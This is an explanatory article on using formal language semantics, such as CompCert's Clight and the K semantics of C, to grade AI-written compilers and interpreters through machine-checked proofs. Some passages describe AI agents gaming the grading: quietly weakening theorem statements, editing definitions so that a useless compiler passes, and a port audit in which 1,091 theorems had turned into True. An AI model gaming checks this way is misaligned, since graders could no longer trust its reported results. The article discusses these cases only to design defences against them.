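# Grading AI-written compilers and interpreters against existing formal language semantics

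## What a formal language semantics is and how it can grade a program

A programming language's syntax defines which texts count as programs, and its semantics defines what those programs do when they run. A formal semantics states the rules of behaviour mathematically, precisely enough to prove theorems from them. Researchers have written formal semantics for several widely used languages, including C, ML (a family of functional languages), WebAssembly (a low-level code that web browsers run) and the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which executes contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A compiler translates programs from a source language into a target language, and an interpreter runs programs directly. Whether either tool is correct depends on what the programs mean, so a formal semantics can serve as the standard for grading it.

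Graders need such a standard because AI systems now write these tools quickly. In February 2026, sixteen instances of Anthropic's Claude wrote a C compiler of 100,000 lines in two weeks. Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that it passed 99% of most test suites but still failed to build some projects. Reading 100,000 lines is hardly practical for a grader. A grader can run tests, but a suite of some thousands of programs gives direct evidence only about those programs, and the language contains infinitely many. To cover the rest, someone has to prove that the compiler is right on every program, which requires an exact definition of "right".

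### The forms a semantics takes

Most languages have an official standard written in prose. A prose rule for addition might be "evaluate both operands and add the results", which doesn't specify which operand to evaluate first or what happens when the sum is too large for the machine. People can argue from a prose standard, but they cannot run it or prove theorems about it.

On paper, researchers write inference rules instead, with the premises above a line and the conclusion below. The rule for addition given by Mansky, in *CS 476*, a set of university lecture slides on language design, is

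$$\frac{e_1 \Downarrow i_1 \qquad e_2 \Downarrow i_2}{e_1 + e_2 \Downarrow i}\quad (i = i_1 + i_2)$$

where $e \Downarrow i$ means "expression $e$ evaluates to the number $i$". This is a big-step rule: it goes from the expression to its final value at once. A small-step rule describes one elementary move, for which the notation is $e \to e'$:

$$\frac{e_1 \to e_1'}{e_1 + e_2 \to e_1' + e_2}$$

If the left operand of a sum can take a step, the whole sum can take that step. Software Foundations' *Small-step Operational Semantics*, a textbook chapter, adds two more rules. One lets the right operand step once the left is a number, and the other replaces a sum of two numbers with its value. With these rules, (0 + 3) + (2 + 4) becomes 3 + (2 + 4), then 3 + 6, then 9. Unlike the big-step rule, the small-step rules fix the order of evaluation.

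The choice between big-step and small-step rules matters more once a language has loops or errors. Suppose variables can hold lists as well as numbers, so a program can try to add 2 to a list. Software Foundations points out that this program and a program that loops forever both have no result under big-step rules, so the rules do not distinguish a meaningless operation from an endless run. Under small-step rules, the endless program keeps stepping while the erroneous one gets stuck. Small-step rules also expose the intermediate states, which matter when another program running at the same time can observe them.

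A mechanized semantics is a language's rules written in a form that a machine can process, usually in a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, HOL4 or Isabelle. A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions and proofs, and the machine checks the proofs. A mechanized semantics can be a relation, which copies the inference rules directly, or a function that computes the result. The function is an executable semantics, because a grader can run it as an interpreter. Rocq accepts only functions that always terminate, so an interpreter for a language with loops needs an extra argument, the "fuel", that limits the number of steps. In *Module Compil*, a Rocq file from a course by Xavier Leroy, the interpreter for a small machine reports that the program terminated, that it got stuck, or that the fuel ran out. If the fuel runs out, the grader does not know whether the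 program loops forever or only needed more fuel.

### A compiler for arithmetic, in full

The usual teaching example, a compiler for sums, is also the oldest. McCarthy and Painter (1967) proved one correct with pen and paper in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*, and hoped that computers would one day check such proofs. Hutton and Bahr (2017), in *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*, call this the first paper on compiler verification. The version here adds multiplication to the one in Isabelle's *Theory ASM*, a machine-checked file.

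The source language consists of whole numbers, variables, + and \*. An environment `env` gives each variable its value. The source semantics is an evaluator:

```
eval(n, env)       = n
eval(x, env)       = env(x)
eval(e1 + e2, env) = eval(e1, env) + eval(e2, env)
eval(e1 * e2, env) = eval(e1, env) * eval(e2, env)
```

On the left of the last two lines, + and \* are symbols in a program. On the right they are ordinary arithmetic.

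The target language is the code of a stack machine, which keeps its numbers in a pile and works only at the top. The notation `v :: stack` stands for the pile `stack` with `v` on top of it. The function `step` gives the effect of one instruction, and `exec` runs a list of them in order:

```
step(PUSH n, stack, env)        = n :: stack
step(LOAD x, stack, env)        = env(x) :: stack
step(ADD, b :: a :: stack, env) = (a + b) :: stack
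step(MUL, b :: a :: stack, env) = (a * b) :: stack

exec([], stack, env)     = stack
exec(i :: p, stack, env) = exec(p, step(i, stack, env), env)
```

The compiler turns an expression into a list of instructions, and `++` joins lists:

```
compile(n)       = [PUSH n]
compile(x)       = [LOAD x]
compile(e1 + e2) = compile(e1) ++ compile(e2) ++ [ADD]
compile(e1 * e2) = compile(e1) ++ compile(e2) ++ [MUL]
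```

The correctness theorem is that for every expression `e`, every stack and every environment,

```
exec(compile(e), stack, env) = eval(e, env) :: stack
```

In words, the compiled code leaves the value of the expression on top of the stack and everything underneath unchanged. McCarthy and Painter's machine had registers instead of a stack, so their theorem needed a similar condition that only the accumulator, which holds the answer, and a range of registers reserved for temporary values may change.

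For 2 + 3\*x with x = 4, the evaluator gives 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. The compiler produces five instructions, which run as follows when the stack starts empty.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| PUSH 2 | 2 |
| PUSH 3 | 3, 2 |
| LOAD x | 4, 3, 2 |
| MUL | 12, 2 |
| ADD | 14 |

The two answers agree for this expression and this value of x. A broken compiler that emitted ADD for both operators would also pass some tests, such as 2 \* 2, so the proof has to cover all expressions.

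It needs one lemma, that running two pieces of code joined together is the same as running one and then the other:

```
exec(p ++ q, stack, env) = exec(q, exec(p, stack, env), env)
```

If `p` is empty, both sides are `exec(q, stack, env)`. If `p` starts with an instruction `i`, both sides begin by applying `step` to `i`, which leaves the same claim for a shorter list.

The theorem itself goes by induction on the expression: prove it for numbers and variables, then for a compound expression on the assumption that it holds for the parts. A number n compiles to `[PUSH n]`, which puts n on the stack, and n is its value. A variable works the same way with LOAD. For addition, write v1 and v2 for the values of `e1` and `e2`. Then

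```
exec(compile(e1 + e2), stack, env)
 = exec(compile(e1) ++ compile(e2) ++ [ADD], stack, env)   definition of compile
 = exec(compile(e2) ++ [ADD], v1 :: stack, env)            lemma, assumption for e1
 = exec([ADD], v2 :: v1 :: stack, env)                     lemma, assumption for e2
 = (v1 + v2) :: stack                                      definition of exec and step
 = eval(e1 + e2, env) :: stack                             definition of eval
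```

The proof for multiplication is the same but uses MUL. For the broken compiler, that case would require v1 + v2 = v1 \* v2 for all numbers, which can't be proved because it is false.

The proof uses the assumption for `e2` when v1 is already on the stack, so the theorem has to cover every stack, even though a user only ever starts from an empty one. *Library Cpdt.StackMachine*, a chapter of Adam Chlipala's textbook on Rocq, begins with the statement for the empty stack, abandons the direct attempt and proves a more general lemma first. The empty-stack statement is true but too weak to support its own induction. A failed proof attempt is therefore not by itself evidence that a compiler is wrong.

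### Who writes what

The example has four parts: the source semantics (`eval`), the target semantics (`step` and `exec`), the compiler, and the proof. *Three program processors for arithmetic expressions*, a student term project, has the same division, with an interpreter for each language, a compiler from one to the other, and a formal proof that interpreting an expression directly gives a result equivalent to compiling it and interpreting the compiled code.

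When an AI submits a compiler, the grader supplies the two semantics and the theorem that connects them, and the AI writes the compiler and the proof. The grader should not let the AI change the definitions. An AI that could edit `eval` might define `eval(e, env) = 0` for every expression and compile everything to `[PUSH 0]`. The theorem would then have a valid one-line proof, but the compiler would be useless. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by one of the developers of the CertiRocq compiler, lists among the open problems that language models may "silently weaken theorem statements to make them easier to prove". The remedy is a frozen statement, in which the submitter may change neither the theorem statement nor any of the definitions it uses.

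If the AI writes an interpreter as a function `run` inside the proof assistant, the theorem is `run(e, env) = eval(e, env)`, which doesn't need a target semantics. The toy `compile` is also a function in the proof assistant's language, so theorems apply to it directly. A proof about a compiler written in an ordinary programming language also requires a semantics of that language. Carlini's agents, for example, wrote their compiler in Rust, so a proof about its code would require a semantics of Rust.

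### What the kernel checks, and what it cannot

In Rocq, the author of a proof writes a script of commands called tactics. Rocq runs the script to build a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument in a small formal language. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects the term. Isabelle and HOL4 work differently inside, but their theorems must also pass through a small kernel. According to *Library Cpdt.StackMachine*, someone who wants to believe a theorem needs to trust only the checker of proof terms, so the script doesn't matter. Chlipala first proves the compiler lemma with a long series of small rewrites, then replaces them all with a single line that calls an automated tactic, and the kernel's check makes both proofs equally trustworthy.

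Machine-checked proofs suit the grading of AI work well, because nobody has to read the proof or trust its author. The CertiRocq developer had Claude prove one of that compiler's transformations correct. The proof took about four days and ran to roughly 7,800 lines, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. A grader can let the proof assistant's kernel check the proof and spend the time on the theorem statement.

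The statement is worth that time because the kernel checks only that the theorem follows from the definitions, not that the definitions describe the real language. Software Foundations has exercises on this, in which the student gets small-step rules with a deliberate mistake. Rocq accepts one version that lacks the rule for the right operand, so 1 + (2 + 3) cannot take a step, and another with an extra rule that lets any number n step to n + 0.

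Proving theorems about the semantics itself can expose some of these mistakes. If the rule for the right operand is missing, we can no longer prove that every expression is either finished or able to step. With the extra rule, that property still holds, but evaluation is no longer deterministic, because 1 + 0 can step to either 1 or (1 + 0) + 0. Both properties would still hold if the semantics defined + as multiplication, so checking them would not catch that mistake.

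Subtler mismatches are more likely in practice. McCarthy and Painter assume that + is the same operation in the source language and on the machine. The toy example makes the same assumption and uses whole numbers of any size, but a real processor's ADD works on registers of, say, 64 bits and wraps around when the sum is too large. For such sums the compiled program would print a wrong number on real hardware even though the proof is still valid, because the error is in `step`. Whoever writes the semantics must also choose what happens when ADD runs with fewer than two numbers on the stack. In Chlipala's machine the run fails explicitly, while in a tutorial for Isabelle the machine continues with a result that the definition leaves almost entirely unspecified. Both are legitimate models, and the kernel accepts either.

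The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked theorem to mean what it seems to mean. For the toy compiler, it consists of the kernel, `eval`, `step`, `exec` and the theorem statement. The compiler and the proof are outside it because the kernel rejects the submission if either is wrong. So the grader doesn't need to know anything about the AI's code, but has to be confident about the definitions.

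### One semantics, many submissions

That confidence takes a lot of work to establish, and for most software the work would have to be repeated for every task. For example, a specification of a sorting function requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. It covers only that function, so the next program needs a new specification, which could contain its own mistakes.

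The position is better for compilers, because `eval` and `exec` together cover every program in both languages and don't mention any particular compiler. The same theorem can be stated for any candidate `compile` function. An optimizing compiler that turns 2 + 3 straight into `[PUSH 5]` must satisfy the same theorem as the plain one and needs only a new proof. The theorem doesn't even fix the order in which the compiler emits code for the operands. Isabelle's compiler emits the left operand's code first and Chlipala's emits the right operand's first, and each satisfies its theorem. The source semantics can also be reused for a compiler that targets a different machine, where only the target side changes. A mistake in a shared semantics affects every grade that depends on it, but reuse also means that more people have had a chance to find the mistake.

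The toy theorem has to change for larger languages. Leroy's *Module Compil* adds assignments, conditionals and while-loops, and its first theorem about whole programs is that if the source program terminates in some state, the compiled program terminates in the same state. A compiler that turned the endless loop `WHILE TRUE SKIP` into code that halts at once would satisfy that theorem. To cover endless runs, Leroy replaces the big-step semantics for commands with a small-step semantics and uses a simulation proof that matches each step of the source program with steps of the machine. C also has undefined behaviour, actions to which the language gives no meaning. A program may then have no final result, or many permitted ones, so a single equation between two results is no longer enough to define a correct compiler.

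## How to state that a compiler preserves meaning

For real languages, the correctness condition compares sets of behaviours instead of two results. Most of the definitions here come from CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and proved correct in Rocq.

### Behaviours

An observable behaviour consists of a trace and an ending. The trace lists the events of a run in order, for example calls to `read` or `printf` with their arguments and results. CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors*, the Rocq file with the definitions, distinguishes four kinds of behaviour:

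- `Terminates(t, r)`: the program produces the finite trace t and ends with exit code r.
- `Diverges(t)`: it produces t, then runs forever without further input or output.
- `Reacts(T)`: it runs forever and produces an infinite trace T, as a server does.
- `Goes_wrong(t)`: it produces t and then gets stuck, because its next action has no meaning.

Beh(p) is the set of all behaviours of the program p. A program that reads a number and prints its double has one behaviour for each possible input, such as `Terminates([read→5, print 10], 0)`. The input is part of the trace, so even a deterministic program can have many behaviours.

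The trace leaves out most of what the machine does. Knothe and Bringmann (2026), who added loop optimizations to CompCert, explain that if the trace recorded every operation, a compiler could not reorder operations or change the control flow. The trace therefore omits ordinary memory reads and writes. C makes an exception for variables marked `volatile`, which programmers use for memory that hardware may also read or change. According to the CompCert manual, each access to a simple volatile variable is an event, so the compiler may not remove it. If a grader's semantics omitted those events, a compiler that deleted writes to a device could still pass.

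### The condition

Write compile(p) = OK(a) when the compiler accepts the source program p and produces the code a. The standard condition is

$$\text{compile}(p) = \text{OK}(a)\ \wedge\ p \text{ cannot go wrong} \implies \text{Beh}(a) \subseteq \text{Beh}(p)$$

where "p cannot go wrong" means that Beh(p) contains no `Goes_wrong` behaviour. In words, everything the compiled code can do is something the source semantics allows. This is semantic preservation, and the inclusion makes a a refinement of p. CompCert's *Module Complements* contains the theorem in almost exactly this form, with a relation for C on the source side and one for assembly on the other.

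In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy rejects the equality Beh(a) = Beh(p) as too strong to be usable. A compiler may pick one of several behaviours that the source language permits, and it may also remove a failure. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, an optimizer can delete the division, so the compiled code runs normally where the source goes wrong.

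If a compiled program has no behaviours, its set of behaviours is trivially included in the source program's. CompCert rules this out with a separate proof that every program has at least one behaviour, and a grader should want the same lemma for any target semantics.

The inclusion is also what a user of the compiler needs. Suppose someone has proved that a C program always prints a prime number and exits with code 0. The assembly code then does the same, because every behaviour of the assembly code is a behaviour of the C program. *Module Complements* proves that the assembly code meets any specification the C program meets, as long as the specification excludes failure.

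### Two C examples

The first example has two functions with visible effects:

```c
int f(void) { printf("f"); return 1; }
int g(void) { printf("g"); return 2; }
int main(void) { return f() + g(); }
```

C does not fix which call comes first. If the trace records only the letters that the program prints, then

```
Beh(p) = { Terminates([f, g], 3), Terminates([g, f], 3) }
Beh(a) = { Terminates([f, g], 3) }
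```

where a is the code from CompCert, which evaluates subexpressions with effects first and works from the left. The inclusion holds and the equality doesn't. A compiler that called g first would be just as correct. If a compiler called f twice, the trace would be [f, f, g], which is not in Beh(p), even though the exit code would still be 3.

CompCert has two semantics for C, one that permits every evaluation order and one that fixes the order CompCert itself uses. The grader should state the theorem with the permissive one. Under the fixed order, a submitted compiler that evaluates `f() + g()` by calling `g` first would fail, even though C allows either order.

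The second example is a comparison that looks as if it must be true:

```c
int main(void) {
  int x = read_int();
  print_int(x + 1 > x);
  return 0;
}
```

With 32-bit integers, the program prints 1 for every x below the largest value, 2147483647. At that value x + 1 overflows, and the C standard makes signed integer overflow undefined behaviour. An optimizer may therefore compile the comparison to the constant 1 and never do the addition. GNU's manual for C describes the same optimization for the test `i < i + 1`.

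This program goes wrong on one input in about four billion. It fails the premise "p cannot go wrong", so the displayed condition guarantees nothing about it, even when x is 5. CompCert's main theorem has no such premise. If compile(p) = OK(a), then for every b in Beh(a) there is a b′ in Beh(p) such that

$$b' = b \quad\text{or}\quad b' = \texttt{Goes\_wrong}(t) \text{ and } b \text{ begins with } t$$

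When x is 5, the only source behaviour that starts with read→5 prints 1, so the compiled code must print 1. When x is 2147483647, the source behaviour is `Goes_wrong([read→2147483647])`, and the compiled code may do anything after the read. For programs that cannot go wrong, this condition reduces to the plain inclusion. A grader should ask for the general condition, since few C programs are free of undefined behaviour on every input.

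CompCert's theorem also guarantees that the compiled program keeps whatever the source program did before the failure. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* warns that in C the misbehaviour can come before the overflow that causes it. A compiler that moved a failing operation ahead of an earlier `printf`, and so lost the output, would violate the theorem.

The result for `x + 1 > x` depends on the semantics as well as the compiler. The CompCert manual defines signed overflow as wrapping modulo 2³² (or 2⁶⁴ for longer types). When `x` is 2147483647, `x + 1` is therefore −2147483648, the comparison is false, and the program must print 0. An optimizer that folds the comparison to 1 is correct under the C standard but wrong under CompCert's semantics. GCC's `-fwrapv` option applies the same wraparound rule. A grader who uses CompCert's semantics should tell submitters about this rule, because their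 compilers may contain optimizations that the standard allows but CompCert's semantics doesn't.

### Forward and backward simulation

Nobody can compare two infinite sets of behaviours element by element, so the proof works on single steps. The author of the proof defines a relation, "matches", between states of the source program and states of the compiled code. For a forward simulation, CompCert's *Module Smallstep* requires that the initial states match, that a matching state is final with the same exit code whenever the source state is final, and that every source step has a counterpart:

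$$s_1 \xrightarrow{t} s_1' \;\wedge\; s_1 \sim_i s_2 \implies \exists\, i', s_2'.\;\; \left(s_2 \xrightarrow{t}{}^{+} s_2' \;\vee\; (s_2 \xrightarrow{t}{}^{*} s_2' \wedge i' < i)\right) \wedge s_1' \sim_{i'} s_2'$$

Here s₁ is a source state, s₂ is a target state, and t is the events of the step. The plus sign means one or more steps, and the star means zero or more. If the source takes a step with events t, the compiled code takes some number of steps with the same events, and the two end in matching states.

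In a semantics where an assignment is one step, `x := 2 + 3*x` matches six steps of the toy compiler's stack machine, which are the five instructions from the earlier example and a sixth to store the result. A command that does nothing, such as SKIP, produces no code, so its step matches zero machine steps.

The index i handles those zero-step cases. Without it, a proof could match every round of an endless source loop with zero machine steps, and the compiled code could halt. The formula allows the compiled code to take no steps only if i decreases, and the order on indices must have no infinite descending chain (the natural numbers are an example). The compiled code must therefore take a step after finitely many zero-step matches, so an endless source run gives an endless target run.

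A backward simulation starts from the compiled code. For each step the compiled code takes, the source either takes one or more steps to a matching state or stays where it is while the index decreases. *Theory Simulation*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, formally defines this condition in Isabelle, along with a second condition that when the compiled code is in a final state, the matching source state is final too. Compiled code that gets stuck satisfies both conditions trivially, so the proof must also show progress, meaning that wherever the source can continue or has ended, the compiled code can also continue or has also ended.

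We want a backward simulation, because the theorem is about every behaviour of the compiled code. A forward simulation shows only that the compiled code can do what the source does. If the source prints 5 and the compiled code prints either 5 or 7 at random, a forward simulation exists because the code can print 5, but the compiler is wrong.

The forward direction is much easier to prove. The proof has one case for each construct of the source language, and in each case the compiler's definition gives the instructions to run. A backward proof may have to start in the middle of those instructions, where the machine's state corresponds to no source state. This happens, for example, after the machine has pushed 2 but before it has multiplied. The matching relation would have to describe all these intermediate states.

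Fortunately, a forward simulation implies a backward one under two conditions, which Knothe and Bringmann state and prove for behaviours in general:

- The target is determinate: external calls are its only source of choice. Two possible steps from the same state make the same call with the same arguments, and if the results are also the same, they lead to the same state.
- The source is receptive: if it can continue after an external call returns one value, it can continue after the call returns any other possible value.

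Suppose the source and the compiled code can both produce the trace t, and the compiled code then produces the event e, say read→7. If the source has not gone wrong by then, it must end, loop silently or produce another event. If it ended or looped silently, the forward simulation would give the compiled code the same behaviour, and determinacy would rule out e. So the source produces some event e′, which the compiled code can also produce by the forward simulation. By determinacy, e′ is the same call as e, perhaps with a different result, such as read→5. Because the source is receptive, it can also produce read→7. Repeating this for each event shows that the source allows everything the compiled code does.

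Assembly code for a single processor thread is determinate. With several threads, its behavior also depends on scheduling, so this shortcut fails and the proof needs a different method.

Compilers translate programs in passes through a series of intermediate languages, and the correctness proofs of the passes compose. If Beh(a) ⊆ Beh(m) and Beh(m) ⊆ Beh(p), then Beh(a) ⊆ Beh(p), and if p cannot go wrong, neither can the intermediate program m. CompCert's *Module Compiler* chains the forward simulations of 21 passes, from C with a fixed evaluation order down to assembly, and converts the result into a backward simulation only at the end. It then adds a backward simulation between C with all evaluation orders and C with the fixed order. This simulation cannot be a forward one because the fixed order drops behaviours.

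The final theorem refers only to the source and target semantics. The intermediate languages appear only in the proof, which the kernel checks, so an AI may invent its own and the grader doesn't need to read their definitions.

### True theorems that are worth little

A valid proof of a weak statement gives the grader little information. Most weak statements are not obviously weak, but in the extreme case the statement is empty. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of CompCert from Rocq to Lean by AI agents. The first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that had become `True`, even though the builds had succeeded.

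**The compiler may refuse programs.** The condition begins with compile(p) = OK(a). A compiler that returns an error for every program satisfies it, as Leroy himself points out. He regards acceptance as a matter of quality, to be settled by testing. A grader can do that with an acceptance corpus, a fixed set of programs that the compiler must accept and compile to code that runs correctly. The alternative is a totality theorem:

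$$\text{well-formed}(p) \implies \exists\, a.\ \text{compile}(p) = \text{OK}(a)$$

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) includes such a theorem for Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote. The definition of "well-formed" belongs in the frozen statement, because a submitter who could edit it might write a definition that no program meets. Even with the theorem, a corpus is useful for confirming that ordinary programs count as well-formed.

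**The source semantics may give some programs no meaning.** If a program goes wrong at its first step, CompCert's theorem allows the compiled code to do anything. For example, CompCert's C gives no meaning to a program that stores a pointer in memory and then inspects its individual bytes, so the theorem doesn't restrict how a compiler handles that code. The grader can find such programs in the acceptance corpus by first running each one through an executable version of the semantics. A program that gets stuck there can only serve as a test, since the theorem guarantees nothing about its compiled code.

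**The theorem may cover only runs that end.** The previous section's theorem about terminating programs lets `WHILE TRUE SKIP` compile to code that halts. A theorem in the other direction, which guarantees only that any result of the compiled code is a result of the source, lets the compiler turn every program into an endless loop, which never has a result. Neither theorem covers a web server, which is supposed to run forever. A divergence clause fixes this by requiring that the source runs forever with a given trace, finite or infinite, if and only if the compiled code does. With `Diverges` and `Reacts` in Beh, the inclusion already contains this clause. Big-step semantics need extra rules for it, which CompCert has and which Knothe and Bringmann extended to cover both finite and infinite traces. Tests add only weak evidence here, because they can show only that a program is still running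 after a time limit and that its output so far is right.

**The theorem may ignore limits on memory.** In CompCert's memory model an allocation always succeeds. A C function that calls itself ten million times has a perfectly good result in the semantics, but on a real machine the program may crash when the stack is full. A compiler that wastes a kilobyte of stack on every call satisfies the same theorem as one that uses sixteen bytes. Another approach is to let the compiled code give up:

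$$\text{Beh}(a) \subseteq \text{Beh}(p) \cup \{\texttt{OutOfMemory}(t) : t \text{ begins some behaviour of } p\}$$

The theorem for CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, allows compiled code to stop early if it runs out of memory. This reflects the limits of real machines, but code that stops at once with an out-of-memory error satisfies the theorem for every program. The grader can require a proved bound on stack and heap use, or run the corpus with fixed limits on both and include some deep recursion. Running time needs a limit too, because the trace doesn't record it. On the Ethereum Virtual Machine, a program uses up "gas" as it executes instructions and stops when the gas runs out, so the limit is part of the semantics.

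**External calls may be too predictable.** Leroy's early theorem assumed a deterministic environment, in which the program's earlier outputs fix its next input. How much this costs depends on how the semantics models a call. Consider a program that reads two numbers and prints their difference. If the semantics treats `read()` as an ordinary function that always returns the same value, and records no event for it, the difference is always 0 and a compiler may print 0 without reading anything. With events, a run on the inputs 5 and 3 has the trace [read→5, read→3, print 2], and code that only prints 0 fails. The theorem should also hold for every environment instead of one that the submitter chose. The obligation in *CompCert4Lean* does this:

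$$\forall p, a, \xi.\ \ \text{compile}(p) = \text{OK}(a) \implies \text{BackwardSim}(C_\xi(p), \mathcal{A}_\xi(a))$$

where ξ describes how external calls behave, and the C semantics and the assembly semantics both use the same ξ. For a test, the grader can link the compiled program with a substitute `read` that returns a different value each time and counts the calls.

**The theorem may cover only whole programs.** Real projects compile each file separately and link the results, and a theorem about single-file programs doesn't imply that this preserves meaning. CompCert has a second theorem for this case. If CompCert compiles every file successfully and the C files can be linked into one program, then the assembly files can also be linked, and the result preserves the meaning of the linked C program. Even this theorem doesn't cover files produced by another compiler, so a corpus should contain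 some projects with several files and libraries.

### Conditions for other language tools

The same semantics can grade tools other than compilers. Each kind of tool has a natural correctness condition, but a useless tool can also satisfy it.

| Tool | Condition | Useless tool that satisfies it | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | If `run(p, fuel)` returns b, then b is in Beh(p) | Always runs out of fuel | If p always terminates, enough fuel gives a result |
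| Optimizer | If p cannot go wrong, Beh(opt(p)) ⊆ Beh(p) | Returns p unchanged | Measurements of speed or code size |
| Type checker | If it accepts p, then p cannot go wrong in the ways that types should exclude | Rejects every program | It accepts every program that the typing rules allow |
| Static analyser | If it reports no error of a given kind in p, no run of p has that error | Warns about every program | A limit on false alarms over a corpus of correct programs |
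| Decompiler | If decompile(a) = q and a cannot go wrong, then q cannot go wrong and Beh(a) ⊆ Beh(q) | Refuses every binary | A corpus of binaries that it must handle |

An interpreter must be sound, meaning that every result it produces is one the relational rules allow. Where the rules allow several results, producing one of them is enough, just as a compiler may pick one evaluation order. A grader who wants all the results, perhaps to use the interpreter as a reference for testing compilers, also needs completeness, meaning that every behaviour in Beh(p) occurs under some setting of the interpreter's choices.

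No type checker that always gives an answer can accept exactly the programs that cannot go wrong, because that property is undecidable. A type checker is therefore complete if it accepts every program that the language's typing rules allow, and the grader must supply those rules along with the semantics. A static analyser usually has no such rules to meet, so the grader can prove that it misses no errors but has to measure how often it raises false alarms.

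For a decompiler, the direction of the inclusion depends on how the recovered source q will be used. A security analyst who studies q needs whatever holds for q to hold for the binary a as well, which requires Beh(a) ⊆ Beh(q). Someone who plans to recompile q for another processor needs Beh(q) ⊆ Beh(a), so that the new program does nothing the old one couldn't. A frozen statement for a decompiler should contain both inclusions if the grader doesn't know which use to expect.

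## C: CompCert's Clight and the K semantics of C

The conditions in the previous section all refer to Beh(p), so grading a C tool requires a definition of Beh(p) for C. Two large definitions are available. CompCert includes one, written in Rocq, for its source language. Researchers at the University of Illinois wrote the other in K, a framework for defining languages by rewriting rules. The two definitions agree on ordinary programs but differ on many obscure ones, so a submission can be right under one and wrong under the other.

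### CompCert C and Clight

CompCert's proof goes through ten languages, each with its own semantics in Rocq. The first two, CompCert C and Clight, are useful as source languages for other people's tools. CompCert C covers almost all of the 2011 C standard, including expressions with side effects such as `x++`. Clight is simpler, and CompCert's first pass produces it from CompCert C. *Mechanized semantics for the Clight subset of the C language* (Blazy and Leroy, 2009) gave an early version of Clight a big-step semantics. The current definition, CompCert's *Module Clight*, is small-step.

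In Clight, evaluating an expression never changes anything. Assignments and calls are statements, so the C statement `y = x++ + f(z);` becomes

```c
t1 = x;
x = t1 + 1;
t2 = f(z);
y = t1 + t2;
```

Here `t1` and `t2` are temporaries, which are variables stored outside memory, so no pointer can refer to them. The `while`, `do` and `for` loops are abbreviations for one infinite loop that a `break` can exit. Clight has 14 forms of expression, 14 forms of statement and 25 rules for program steps, although these rely on much longer definitions of C's arithmetic and memory. A compiler proof needs at least one case for each rule, so an AI has much less to prove if its back end starts from Clight instead of CompCert C.

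CompCert's name for the rule for assignment is `step_assign`. Written as an inference rule, without the details for bit-fields (struct members a few bits wide), it is

$$\frac{a_1 \Downarrow_{\text{place}} \ell \qquad a_2 \Downarrow v_2 \qquad \text{cast}(v_2, \tau_2, \tau_1) = v \qquad \text{store}(\tau_1, m, \ell, v) = m'}{(f,\ a_1 = a_2,\ k,\ e,\ \mathit{le},\ m) \xrightarrow{\ \varepsilon\ } (f,\ \texttt{skip},\ k,\ e,\ \mathit{le},\ m')}$$

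A state contains the current function f, the statement to run, the work k that remains after it, the local variables e, the temporaries le and the memory m. The premises require that the left side a₁ denotes a memory location ℓ, that the right side a₂ has a value v₂, that converting v₂ from its type τ₂ to a₁'s type τ₁ gives v, and that storing v at ℓ turns m into m′. The program then takes one step with no event (ε is the empty trace) and continues with m′.

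Suppose `p` has type `unsigned char *` and points to the last byte of a 4-byte array, at offset 3. For `*p = 300;`, v₂ is 300 and v is 44, because an `unsigned char` keeps only the remainder modulo 256. If `p` pointed just past the end, at offset 4, the store would fail, making the fourth premise false. No other rule applies to an assignment, so the program would get stuck, which counts as `Goes_wrong`.

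### Memory, events and clightgen

CompCert models memory as a collection of separate blocks. Each global variable, local variable and result of `malloc` has its own block, and a pointer is a pair of a block and an offset in it. Adding to a pointer changes only the offset, so arithmetic on a pointer into one block cannot produce a pointer into another.

Every byte also has a permission. From strongest to weakest, these are Freeable, Writable, Readable and Nonempty, and a Nonempty byte allows only pointer comparisons. Local variables start out Freeable. Returning from a function frees their blocks, so a later access through a leftover pointer gets stuck. A `const` global variable is only Readable, so a write to it also gets stuck. But a `const` local variable is Freeable like any other local, so a program can change it through a cast pointer, although the C standard makes this undefined.

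CompCert checks bounds against whole blocks. *Defining the Undefinedness of C* (Hathhorn, Ellison and Roșu, 2015) gives an example with the array `char a[2][2]`. The pointer `&a[0][1] + 1` lies just past the end of the first row, at the same address as `a[1][0]`. Writing through that pointer is undefined in C because it came from the first row, but the write succeeds in CompCert because all of `a` is one block.

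The events are the interface between the program and the outside world. An older copy of CompCert's events file at IRISA, a French research laboratory, lists four kinds: system calls, volatile loads, volatile stores and annotations. The values in an event are numbers or addresses in global variables. Events identify these addresses by the variable's name, not its block number, so a compiler is free to rearrange memory. A grader who adds a new target machine must make its external calls produce the same events.

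In CompCert C, reading a volatile variable produces an event. Evaluating a Clight expression never does, so CompCert's first pass turns each volatile access into a separate built-in statement that produces the event. If an AI-written front end translated a volatile read into an ordinary Clight expression, the Clight program would lack the event, and no theorem that starts from Clight would rule out this error. A front end therefore needs its own theorem, with CompCert C as the source language.

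To state a theorem about a particular C file, the grader can use CompCert's clightgen tool, which translates the file into a Clight syntax tree in a Rocq file. Since version 3.10, according to CompCert's release notes, it can also produce CompCert C. Any theorem is then about the tree, so the trusted base includes clightgen and the parser inside it. Clight has two variants, one that stores function parameters in memory and one that keeps them in temporaries, and the frozen statement has to name one.

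### The K semantics of C

In K, the state of a running program is a set of labelled cells, called a configuration. The cell `k` holds the computations still to do, `env` maps variables to locations, and `mem` maps locations to their contents. A rule matches parts of some cells and rewrites them. For example, Ellison and Roșu (2012), in *An Executable Formal Semantics of C with Applications*, give this rule for a simple language with the address operator `&`:

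$$\langle \&X \cdots\rangle_{k}\ \langle \cdots X \mapsto L \cdots\rangle_{env} \;\Rightarrow\; \langle L \cdots\rangle_{k}\ \langle \cdots X \mapsto L \cdots\rangle_{env}$$

If the next thing to evaluate is `&X`, and the environment maps X to location L, then `&X` becomes L. The dots stand for the rest of each cell, and a rule can omit cells it doesn't use. The full C definition had more than 60 cells and 1,163 rules, of which only 77 cover statements and 505 cover declarations and types. Ellison and Roșu spent 18 person-months on it.

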